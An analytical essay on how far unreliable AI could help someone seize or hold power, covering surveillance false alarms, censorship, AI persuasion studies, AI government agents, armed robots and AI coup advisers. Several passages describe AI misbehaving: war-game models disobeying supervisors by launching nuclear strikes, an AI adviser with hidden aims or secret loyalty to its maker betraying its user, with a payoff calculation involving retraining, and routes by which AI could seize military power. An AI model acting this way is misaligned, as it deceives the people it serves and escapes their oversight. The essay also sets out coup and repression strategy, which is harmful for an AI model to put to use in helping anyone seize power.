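Better AI would help a ruler a great deal, even if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". The 99% system could cut its false alarms from 10,000 to 10 and still catch six or seven of the ten threats. The 90% system would most likely catch nobody at that setting. Accuracy of 99% seems very optimistic for predicting who will turn against a government, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic.

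Even 10,000 false alarms might be manageable for a large police force. In 1989 the Stasi had roughly 5,500 full-time employees for every million East Germans, so in a force of that size each employee would have to check about two people. A usurper with few helpers has no such force. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that having a person verify each alert creates a backlog, while letting the AI act alone turns every small error into a punishment.

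A second AI system could check the people the first one flagged. If it were also 99% accurate and its errors were independent of the first system's, it would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 10,000 to about 100. But AI systems tend to make similar mistakes, and a student who reads banned authors for a thesis would probably look suspicious to both.

### China's health codes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, China gave people a health code that was usually green, yellow or red. The color could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people's codes turned red and they had to quarantine, with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal.

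In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to withdraw their money from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of the system. It was a political failure, even though the technology worked exactly as the officials intended, because it taught people that officials could change the codes at will. The local officials were solving a problem of their own, but they damaged public trust in the whole regime.

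That November, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the pandemic restrictions. On December 7 the government abruptly lifted most of the rules, though it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash": a government tightens control until public anger becomes dangerous, then suddenly loosens it.

The episode is only moderate evidence that false alarms endanger a ruler. People had lived under lockdowns for nearly three years and would have been angry even if every code had been correct. The government also survived, and it made concessions on public health but kept all its political control.

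### Rulers who don't mind false alarms

A ruler who wants to frighten everyone may hardly mind 10,000 false alarms. Terror still works when some of its victims are not opponents, as long as staying quiet is noticeably safer than opposing the regime. A system that flagged 99% of opponents and 1% of everyone else would easily meet that condition, and so would much less accurate ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept part of this. People who believe that AI sees everything censor themselves, so the regime gets more obedience than its cameras could enforce. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. But they argue that the bluff also has drawbacks for the regime. Grievances over wrongful punishments build up, and people who have seen the system make mistakes may stop fearing it. Fear also hides discontent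 from the ruler, and the few real threats get lost among the false alarms.

The evidence on backlash is mixed. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* describes research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese police forces buy more facial-recognition AI where there is more unrest, and that using it suppresses dissent. But Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, note that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened, though they acknowledge that there might have been even more without the surveillance.

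People may also get used to clumsy repression. Zirui Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff* suggests that many citizens of authoritarian states hardly object to censorship because censors remove harmless material as well as political threats, which makes censorship seem normal. If that is right, a censor that makes many mistakes could provoke less anger than a precise one. This probably doesn't extend to harsher measures, since being barred from leaving home is much worse than losing a post about a pop star.

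The problem of buried signals is harder for a ruler to dismiss, because fear can deter mass protests without revealing which few officers are planning a coup.

### Known targets and unknown dissidents

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is bad at picking out risky strangers from millions of ordinary citizens but good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. In 2019, for example, the Moscow subway's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone.

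Face recognition is easier to check than a prediction about who will join an uprising. An officer can compare two photographs, and engineers can measure the error rate before anyone relies on the system. People can cover their faces, as protesters in Hong Kong did with masks and umbrellas, but they can't easily change them. A prediction that someone will join an uprising next spring can't be checked in the same way, because the outcome isn't settled yet and depends partly on what other people do. And once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home, so the patterns in last month's data stop working.

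Plotters usually know which legislators, judges, senior officers and journalists they need to find on the first day. In Seoul, the counterintelligence command already had a list of politicians to detain. Error-prone AI could therefore be quite useful for tracking people during a takeover, although the plotters would still have to arrest them. Unknown opponents matter more later, when a new ruler has to work out who might organize resistance.

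### Why censorship AI fails in a crisis

People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which also weakens AI that learns from them. The data contain few examples of the speech that a censor most needs to recognize. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested this on censorship in China, using 10 million posts from the social media platform Weibo and a model that a Chinese company uses to score how politically sensitive a post is (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, reports that accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really want.

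Giving the AI more censored posts barely helped, but it did help to add posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete them. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on the more accurate information freer societies produce, though they don't acknowledge it.

A censorship system that performs well through ten calm years has mostly processed posts from calm periods, so its errors will be concentrated in the week when a protest is spreading. Those errors are also correlated, because everyone who suddenly starts speaking openly uses language that the AI has rarely encountered.

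The problem may be smaller for today's large language models. They are trained on text from all over the world, much of it uncensored, so they already have something like the Twitter data that helped in Yang's experiment. But no training data can include a form of protest that people have only just invented, such as the blank sheets of paper protesters held up in 2022, which contained no forbidden words.

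A reader commenting on Farrell's post objects that the Chinese regime has lasted since 1949 with the help of informants and reports from local officials, and could keep using them whatever happens to its AI. That is a fair point about China. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that its digital surveillance rests on a dense network of neighborhood committees, local police stations and party officials. They worry more about governments that lack such a network but can now buy ready-made surveillance systems. A usurper who bought one would still lack the people who make up for its mistakes.

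### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can do a propagandist's job. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

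In the first two experiments, AI moved people by about 14 points on average. The table shows how far it beat each group of humans.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win bonuses. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

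AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. An AI that invents figures might therefore work well for propaganda, even though it would be a liability in a tax office.

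These effects mostly wear off. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would willingly talk to a government chatbot for that long.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while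 the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

The two studies agree that AI is persuasive when people listen to it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to talk to it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

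A dictator might be able to force people to have the conversation, for instance by making it a condition of getting a university place. None of these experiments shows whether that would work. People who can't leave may resist the message, and frightened people will say it convinced them whether or not it did.

### Wasted messages and exposed ones

A propagandist can tolerate most messages failing because a failed message usually leaves its reader's views unchanged, another costs almost nothing to send, and nobody has to find or repair the failures. Even the tiny effect of secret persuasion could matter on a large scale. If it held for 10 million users, 1 percentage point would be 100,000 people. That might be enough for a ruler who needs only a narrow win in a referendum.

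The AI does have to comply with requests for propaganda. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Several models raised belief in the theories about as well as they lowered it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Refusal may therefore be a bigger obstacle for a propagandist than incompetence, though only until the propagandist finds a more compliant model. Later corrections could reverse the increase in belief, and people who had talked to a misleading AI hardly repeated its claims in mock social media posts.

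Secrecy requires much more reliability than persuasion, because a single message can expose a covert campaign. Suppose each message has a one in 100,000 chance of giving the campaign away, perhaps because an AI posing as a citizen posts part of its instructions. A ruler who sends a million messages should expect about ten such slips and is almost certain to have at least one, even though the AI keeps the secret in 99.999% of messages.

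One mistake can expose the other messages too. Outside researchers covertly used AI accounts to debate people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the researchers stopped after an ethical backlash, and Reddit then allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. Anyone could then study comments that had fooled readers at the time. If a head of government were preparing an executive coup, a similar archive could give opponents proof of a plan they had only suspected.

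Exposure also makes later messages less effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. Knowing only that a message comes from AI seems to matter less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

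Open persuasion has no secret for opponents to expose, and in the experiment by Velez and colleagues it was far more effective than covert persuasion. A ruler therefore has little reason to risk persuading people covertly, unless they would refuse to listen to open persuasion. The risk is smaller for a ruler who already controls the press and the courts, because opponents who discover a covert campaign have fewer ways to use what they find.

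### Paperwork and judgment

Governments have begun to hand administrative work to AI agents. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan, which is to have agents run half of federal operations within two years. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reports that in November the cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run them. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among the first partners. Dubai's own program will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

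The announcements give figures for partners, possible uses and people to train, but public figures on how many cases the agents handle, or how many they get wrong, are hard to find. The target is also ambiguous. If most government operations are routine tasks such as renewing licenses and checking forms, a country could automate half of them and leave every difficult decision to officials.

Routine cases suit error-prone AI because the rules determine the answer and the person affected often notices a mistake. Suppose AI agents calculate a million pensions and get 98% of them right. If everyone with a wrong pension complains, and an official can correct ten a day, about nine officials could fix all 20,000 errors within a year. If nobody complains, officials would have to recheck all million pensions to find the errors, which would take more than 400 officials at the same pace.

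Complaints are an imperfect check on errors even in a free country, since few people report an error in their favor. A ruler who punishes complainers also loses many of the reports of other errors. Repression hurts administration much as it hurts censorship in Yang's experiment, by making people hide the information that would correct the system.

Complaints also reveal bad instructions, which more reliable AI would not fix. In the late 2010s Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, and demanded repayment of welfare benefits that the estimates did not justify. The computers followed the rule they were given, but the estimates were wrong for many people with irregular work. In 2020, after public protest and legal challenges, the government agreed to repay A$721 million. A state that ignored protests and controlled its courts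 might have kept collecting the money and turning people against it.

Decisions that need judgment have fewer checks. If a governor reports a grain shortage, an AI agent may have to decide whether the report is honest and which other province should give up its supplies. The rules don't settle these questions, and a mistake may not show until people go hungry. The UAE's plan also includes this kind of work. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, lists strategy, foresight and policy among the areas the plan covers.

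The UAE seems to want AI agents to work alongside officials rather than replace them. The official Huda Al Hashimi described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", and the government intends to train more than 80,000 employees to use AI agents, according to Ata, in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. With that many people involved, the government can tolerate agents that make mistakes and leave the hard cases to officials. A usurper whom the civil service won't obey would have to give the agents the hard cases too.

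## Autonomous security forces facing crowds and unforeseen crises

AI that finds opponents is of limited use to a would-be ruler if nobody will arrest them. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) borrows the delivery industry's term for the final stretch of a parcel's journey to describe this gap. Lian argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still need people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

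Armed machines could in principle handle physical enforcement too. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that autocracies' need for humans to carry out their orders limits how repressive they can be, and that AI would remove this limit. The protection Lian describes lasts only while the enforcers are people. How long that will be depends partly on how reliable a machine has to be before a ruler would prefer it to a police officer who might refuse orders.

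### The standard a machine has to meet

On the worst day of a crisis, robots may not need to be very reliable to serve a ruler better than human police. Suppose a police unit has a 50% chance of obeying an order to clear a square by force and, if it obeys, a 90% chance of doing so without a disaster. The order then works 45% of the time. Robots that always obey would give the ruler better odds even if they cleared the square without a disaster only half the time.

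The standard is much higher on ordinary days, when the police nearly always obey. Robots patrolling a capital might have 10,000 encounters a day in which they must judge whether someone is a threat. If they wrongly shot someone once in 100,000 encounters, they would be 99.999% reliable but would still wrongly shoot someone every ten days on average, or about 36 times a year.

With an error rate *r* and *N* encounters, the chance of no wrongful shooting is about

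*e*^(−*rN*).

Over a year, *N* is 3.65 million encounters, so a 90% chance of no wrongful shootings requires an error rate of about one in 35 million. Demonstrating that rate at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 104 million encounters without an error, or 28 years of patrols, so nobody could do it in advance.

Human police don't meet this standard either. *The Washington Post* counted roughly 1,000 fatal police shootings a year in the United States in the decade to 2024, and about 6% of the people killed were unarmed. Around 50 million US residents have contact with the police each year, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Police therefore fatally shoot very roughly one unarmed person for every 800,000 people they have contact with, so the imaginary robots would be about eight times worse. The comparison is crude, since some shootings of unarmed people are lawful,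 some shootings of armed people are unlawful, and one person can have several encounters.

Errors would also cluster in ways that an average rate doesn't show. On the day of a mass protest, the robots might have 50,000 encounters, and smoke, noise and panic might raise the error rate to one in 1,000. They would then wrongly shoot 50 people in an afternoon, more than in a normal year. If they all ran the same software and it misclassified a firework as a gunshot, many of those shootings could happen within a few seconds.

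### Why crowds are hard to read

Most people in a protest may be marching peacefully while a few throw stones and others try to get home from work. Their intentions can be hard to read, since someone who picks up a bottle may be about to throw it or to put it in a bin. Intentions also change, and a calm crowd can panic when a door closes. Some people may even want the robots to overreact, because footage of one shooting a student would harm the regime more than a speech would.

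Military drones already struggle with easier versions of this problem. Steckler (2026) explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that drones detect familiar types of equipment and personnel reasonably well, but have trouble telling combatants from noncombatants or friends from enemies. The best object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene are far too slow for battle, and a riot allows little more time to react.

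More training data would help, but nobody has the right kind. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. A security force has no comparable record of riots, least of all riots against a government that has just taken power. Fixing one fault can also create another. Steckler describes researchers who trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, after which the vehicles swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. A robot retrained after it failed to stop an attacker might similarly become too quick to shoot.

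People also learn to fool machines. US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The caution that made the cars safe for pedestrians also made them easy for anyone to stop.

Even with perfect perception, the robots would need a goal, and the people in charge may not agree on one. A police commander might want the square empty by midnight, a minister might want nobody to die, and the ruler might care most about whether a bigger crowd comes back tomorrow. Engineers can easily score the commander's goal in training, but robots trained only to empty squares might do it so brutally that crowds return the next day.

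### Too much force, too little, and force against the wrong side

Excessive force has sometimes brought down a government and sometimes kept one in power. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The regiment mutinied the next morning, and the tsar abdicated three days later. In September 2025, police in Nepal killed 19 protesters in one day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. But apartheid lasted more than 30 years after South African police killed 69 people, by the official count, at Sharpeville in 1960. Iran's rulers also survived a far larger massacre in January 2026.

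The outcome depends greatly on whether the security forces hold together after the killings, not only on the number of deaths. The Volynsky Regiment obeyed the order to fire and then couldn't bear to do it again. Robots would give the ruler an advantage here because they would not mutiny out of guilt. But killings can also bring more people onto the streets and make officials resign, whether humans or machines fired the shots.

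Robots may also make it harder for a ruler to escape blame. A government can say a frightened officer disobeyed instructions, and put the officer on trial. If the public knows the robots do what the ruler orders, each killing looks like the ruler's decision. The ruler can blame a software fault, but this excuse undermines the threat the robots are supposed to pose, and it becomes less believable with each use.

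Robots that use too little force could let a crowd overthrow the ruler. In July 2022, protesters in Sri Lanka overran the president's residence while security forces fired into the air, and the president fled the country. If a line of robots lets one group through, people watching learn that the robots may not shoot, and the next group will be larger. A ruler can change the robots' settings to make them less cautious, but has to do so before the crowd reaches the palace.

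Any rule about when to fire trades these two errors against each other. A stricter rule saves bystanders but lets more attackers through. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a similar tradeoff in surveillance, between false alarms and missed threats, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Someone has to choose the setting in advance, and the right one may change over the course of a day.

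A ruler can lose their few human allies if robots attack the wrong side. A police chief whose officers have just come under fire from the ruler's robots may change sides before anyone explains the mistake. Human soldiers also attack their own side by mistake. In December 1989, the day after Romania's dictator fled, soldiers guarding Bucharest's Otopeni airport mistook a convoy of reinforcements for terrorists and opened fire, killing more than 40 people. During a coup, both sides may wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles, and a unit that is loyal in the morning may change sides by evening. Robots would need information about such changes within minutes.

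### When no order fits

Security forces sometimes face crises that their orders don't cover. On November 9, 1989, an East German spokesman mistakenly announced that citizens could cross the border immediately. Thousands of people went to the checkpoints in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Strasse, phoned his superiors and got no useful answer. He opened the barrier at about 11:30 p.m. because the crowd kept growing and he was afraid that people would get hurt.

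A robot that followed its standing orders would have kept the barrier shut. It might then have had to choose between letting the crowd break through and firing on people who believed they had permission to cross. East Germany's leaders had not decided which they preferred, so obedience alone could not have told the robot what to do. To do better than Jäger, a robot would need to be aligned in the full sense, able to work out what its rulers would want once they understood the situation. In this case, there may have been no answer to that question.

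Language models have done poorly in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews an experiment in which five models acted as military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All five escalated at first, some in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. Violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones, but most models occasionally took extreme steps, including nuclear attacks. In a second study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

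These results are weak evidence about a security force in 2026. The models included GPT-4 and o3-mini, which are now old, and a model that knows it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would with real weapons. But the pattern of mostly moderate behavior with rare extremes would be especially bad for a ruler, because a commander might watch such a system for months and see nothing wrong.

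Inspection can't yet settle the question either. Under a 1987 arms-control treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, because the warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behavior in an AI system before it happens.

### What armed machines can do in 2026

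Most armed drones still need a person to fly them. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, and most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that all the unmanned systems in their war need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Older air-defense weapons are more autonomous in one respect, because they can fire by themselves once a crew switches on an automatic mode.

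| System | What it can do by itself | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Typical first-person-view drone | Very little | Power it on, fly it and choose the target |
| Drone with AI guidance | Navigate without GPS, or finish an attack on a chosen target after losing contact with the pilot | Launch it and choose the target |
| Drone swarm | Share information and coordinate movements, though not yet dependably | At least one pilot controls the group |
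| Air-defense weapon in automatic mode | Detect, select and fire at fast incoming objects | Decide when to switch it on, supervise and reload it |
| Waymo robotaxi | Drive on roads the company has approved | Advise the car remotely in difficult situations |

AI guidance has made drones much more useful without making them precise. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that it raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 75%, an army has to launch one or two drones for one to arrive, down from about seven. This is a big improvement in trench warfare, where a stray drone usually lands in a field. In a capital, the quarter that miss would land among homes and offices.

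The best-documented errors come from air defense. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries but had little time to question what their screens showed. A Pentagon advisory board later observed that with about 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot units, the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very unlikely failure could kill. Robots on patrol would also have many chances to make a fatal mistake, and people in a crowd are harder to identify than aircraft.

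Police robots have mostly been simpler than military ones. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, but an officer steered it. New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station for a few months from late 2023. It couldn't use the stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

These machines also depend on people to keep them charged and connected. A small drone often flies for only about 20 minutes on a battery. Keeping 100 of them over a square for three days would take more than 21,000 battery changes, or 300 an hour. Automatic charging stations can do some of this work, but technicians have to maintain them.

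A drone that takes orders by radio is vulnerable to jamming, so some Ukrainian units connect theirs to the pilot by a long fiber-optic cable. A drone that makes its own decisions would avoid the problem, but if it can't receive messages, the ruler can't call it off. The more a ruler protects machines against interference, the more he has to rely on how they act when nobody can correct them.

Some of these limits may not last long. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that competition for speed could eventually push humans out of military decisions, but he expected the shift to take decades. AI has since improved faster than many people expected. But armies replace their equipment more slowly than software improves, so building the robots and learning to fight with them may be the slow part.

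### Why hard power is difficult to seize

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that it would be much harder for AI to take over a military's weapons by itself than some writers suggest. The US military has more than 2 million troops, and its equipment is generally locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

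An AI could seize the arsenal only after the military had replaced much of it with uncrewed machines, and militaries change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The US Replicator program was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them a model that costs about $100,000.

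Steckler considers three routes by which AI could seize military power: taking existing weapons, building its own, or convincing armed forces not to fight. Steckler argues that the obstacles to each route together make the worst outcomes improbable. This reasoning is sound within a single route, where every step has to work, but the three routes are alternatives. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27%.

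The argument also changes when a person leads the power grab. A defense minister doesn't need to hack a locked arsenal, because the people with the keys will open it on orders. In Seoul, special forces flew to the National Assembly because commanders told them to. But Steckler's point about dependence on crews, mechanics and guards, any of whom can delay, also applies to a human plotter. Someone who hopes to replace soldiers with today's machines would still need a lot of people.

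Davidson and colleagues accept that today's military systems aren't autonomous or widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. They worry about later AI, which could design and build a new force so quickly and secretly that nobody notices in time. In one of their scenarios, a company's robots manufacture an army of tiny drones that patrol the capital and suppress opposition. Replicator's slow progress is some evidence against a quick build-up. But it was a peacetime program that had to work through the existing bureaucracy, and Steckler thinks a total war with a comparably strong enemy would lower most, but not all, of the barriers. A usurper in a small country would also need far fewer machines than the US military does.

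### Guarding a few places and supporting human units

A ruler might only need machines that can guard a few buildings while the rest of the country waits to see who has won. Keeping people outside a fence requires much less judgment than clearing a square, and people who stay away from the fence are in little danger. Fear deters resistance best when keeping quiet is clearly safer. Machines patrolling a neighborhood can mistakenly harm people who are keeping quiet, so their errors undermine that deterrence more than errors at a fence do.

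The failure of martial law in Seoul suggests how much simple obedience could matter. Ending martial law took the votes of 151 of the National Assembly's 300 members, and 190 got past the police. If the police had kept out 40 more, the vote could not have passed that night.

But guarding the building would have stopped being a bounded task once legislators with a right to enter arrived. The guards would have had to physically stop them, probably on live television. A robot that only stood in the way might have been disabled as easily as the robotaxi with a cone on its hood, and one that used force might have injured or killed a member of the Assembly. The members might also have found another way to vote.

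Security robots might also deter crowds simply by being there. People who have never seen the robots shoot can't be sure that they won't, and that doubt may hold a crowd back for a night. It is unlikely to last for months, because people will test the robots and share what they learn. Military coups, which often end within a day, can therefore rely on this deterrent more than a lasting dictatorship can.

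The most realistic force for the near future combines people and machines. A retired US Army colonel who paired drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq in 2006 told Steckler that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time when the two worked together, compared with 80% when each operated alone. If that is right, pairing them cut failures from one in five to as few as one in 20. But this is a commander's estimate from a different kind of work, and a later Army program that paired Apaches with another drone went so badly that some units left the drones at home.

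*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that some Chinese police now work from command centers, a little like drone pilots, while AI does tasks that officers used to do. A would-be ruler might like this arrangement because it keeps human judgment but reduces the number of people whose loyalty matters. If one operator could supervise 50 robots, a force of 1,000 robots would need 20 operators at a time, or 60 in three shifts, and 60 loyal people are easier to find than several thousand.

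Operators who never meet the crowd may also be more willing to hurt it. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they thought were the strongest electric shocks to a man in another room. When he was in the same room, 40% did. Each version had only 40 participants, and a laboratory is very different from a police command center. Still, protesters have often won soldiers over by talking to them, and they can't easily talk to an operator in a distant building.

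A ruler could also work around refusals more easily with remotely operated robots than with soldiers. When a colonel in Seoul told reinforcements not to cross a bridge, the soldiers stayed with the colonel. If a remote operator refuses, a supervisor may be able to transfer the robots to another operator within seconds. The remaining operators would each have more robots to control and less time for each decision, so the ruler would face less disobedience but more errors.

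A ruler could also leave everyday policing to people and deploy the machines only when the police might refuse orders. This would avoid the regular wrongful shootings, and it fits the earlier calculation, in which the reliability standard for machines is lowest on the worst day. But the machines would face their first real crowd on the day that decides whether the regime survives. The police would also notice that the ruler had bought replacements for them, which might make them more willing to change sides.

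All these arrangements keep some people involved in the final step of using force, and a lawful government can decide who they are. Davidson and colleagues recommend that orders to military AI pass through several officials, or that several senior officers approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. Sixty operators who all answer to one person are a weak check on a power grab. They would be a stronger check if they worked for separate agencies and nobody could transfer control of a robot between agencies without a second signature.

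## Relying on an AI adviser to plan a seizure of power

Someone with enough force to take a capital still has to decide whether to try, when to start and whom to trust. Human advisers can help with these decisions only if the would-be ruler tells them about the plot, so fewer people would know about it if he relied on an AI adviser instead. But unreliable advice is especially dangerous in planning, because he has little chance to find out that it is bad before acting on it.

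### Why one attempt is a poor test

Suppose a ruler thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. Attempts succeed 80% of the time when a good adviser recommends them and 50% of the time when a poor one does. After one success, the chance that the adviser is good rises only from 50% to 62%. After one failure it falls to 29%, but the ruler may then be in prison and unable to use that information.

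Good opportunities are also rare, so even a fairly accurate adviser will often recommend acting at the wrong time. Suppose an attempt would have an 80% chance of success on 20 occasions out of 100, and a 30% chance on the other 80. An adviser that judges each kind of occasion correctly 80% of the time will recommend acting on 16 of the good occasions and 16 of the bad ones. A ruler who follows this advice will succeed only 55% of the time. If an attempt needs a 75% chance of success to break even, the adviser has to be right about 97% of the time before its recommendations are worth following.

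A disloyal adviser can do worse damage without saying anything false. Imagine 200 intelligence reports on the mood of the army, 120 of which suggest that officers would defend the government. To encourage the ruler to go ahead, the adviser could quote only 20 reports, 16 of them about discontented officers. Every quotation would be accurate, but the ruler would underestimate the army's support for the government.

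### Able viziers and loyal mediocrities

Rulers have long had this problem with human advisers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why dictators often hire mediocre people. A vizier, or chief minister, can betray the ruler to plotters. An able vizier is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. A mediocre vizier can't tell, and stays loyal because he could be killed for backing the losing side. The political scientist Gehlbach, who is building on this work, describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

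A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. The ruler's enemies are strong with probability *q*, and the vizier judges their strength correctly with probability *a*. He gains *R* by joining strong enemies, who win, and loses *L* by joining weak ones, who don't. A vizier who judges the enemies to be strong will join them if

*qaR* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*L*.

When *R* and *L* are equal, this simplifies to *a* > 1 − *q*. If the enemies are strong 20% of the time, the ruler can trust a vizier who is right at most 80% of the time, but a more accurate one will defect whenever the enemies look strong. If they are strong 40% of the time, the limit falls to 60%. The least secure rulers therefore have to settle for the least able advisers, as Egorov and Sonin also conclude. A vizier who was right 97% of the time would be far above both limits.

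One of the two economists called their model a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor basis for precise forecasts. The same pattern also has other explanations. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, traces it to what subordinates could do if the dictator fell, since someone the next government would gladly employ has less reason to protect the current one.

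McMahon and Slantchev, by contrast, advise rulers to appoint the ablest general and limit the army's resources. Limiting an adviser's resources is harder, because an adviser's main resource is information, and a ruler who withholds it gets worse advice.

### When the vizier is software

An AI with no aims of its own gains nothing from joining the ruler's enemies and has no career to continue under the next government, so *R* and *L* in the formula are both zero. Its advantage over a human vizier is that the ruler has no reason to prefer a mediocre adviser and can use the most capable model available.

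The advantage is lost if the AI has hidden aims or a secret loyalty to its maker, because it could then gain from betrayal. It may also have less to lose than a vizier who faces execution. Suppose *L*, the loss from a failed betrayal, is a tenth of *R*, the gain from a successful one, and the enemies are strong 20% of the time. Even an adviser that can't judge the enemies at all then gains on average from betrayal, since 0.2 × 1 is more than 0.8 × 0.1. A less capable model would give worse advice without being more loyal. If the AI expected its ruler to retrain it after a failed betrayal, it might have more to lose, and limited ability might then deter it from betrayal, as it does a mediocre vizier.

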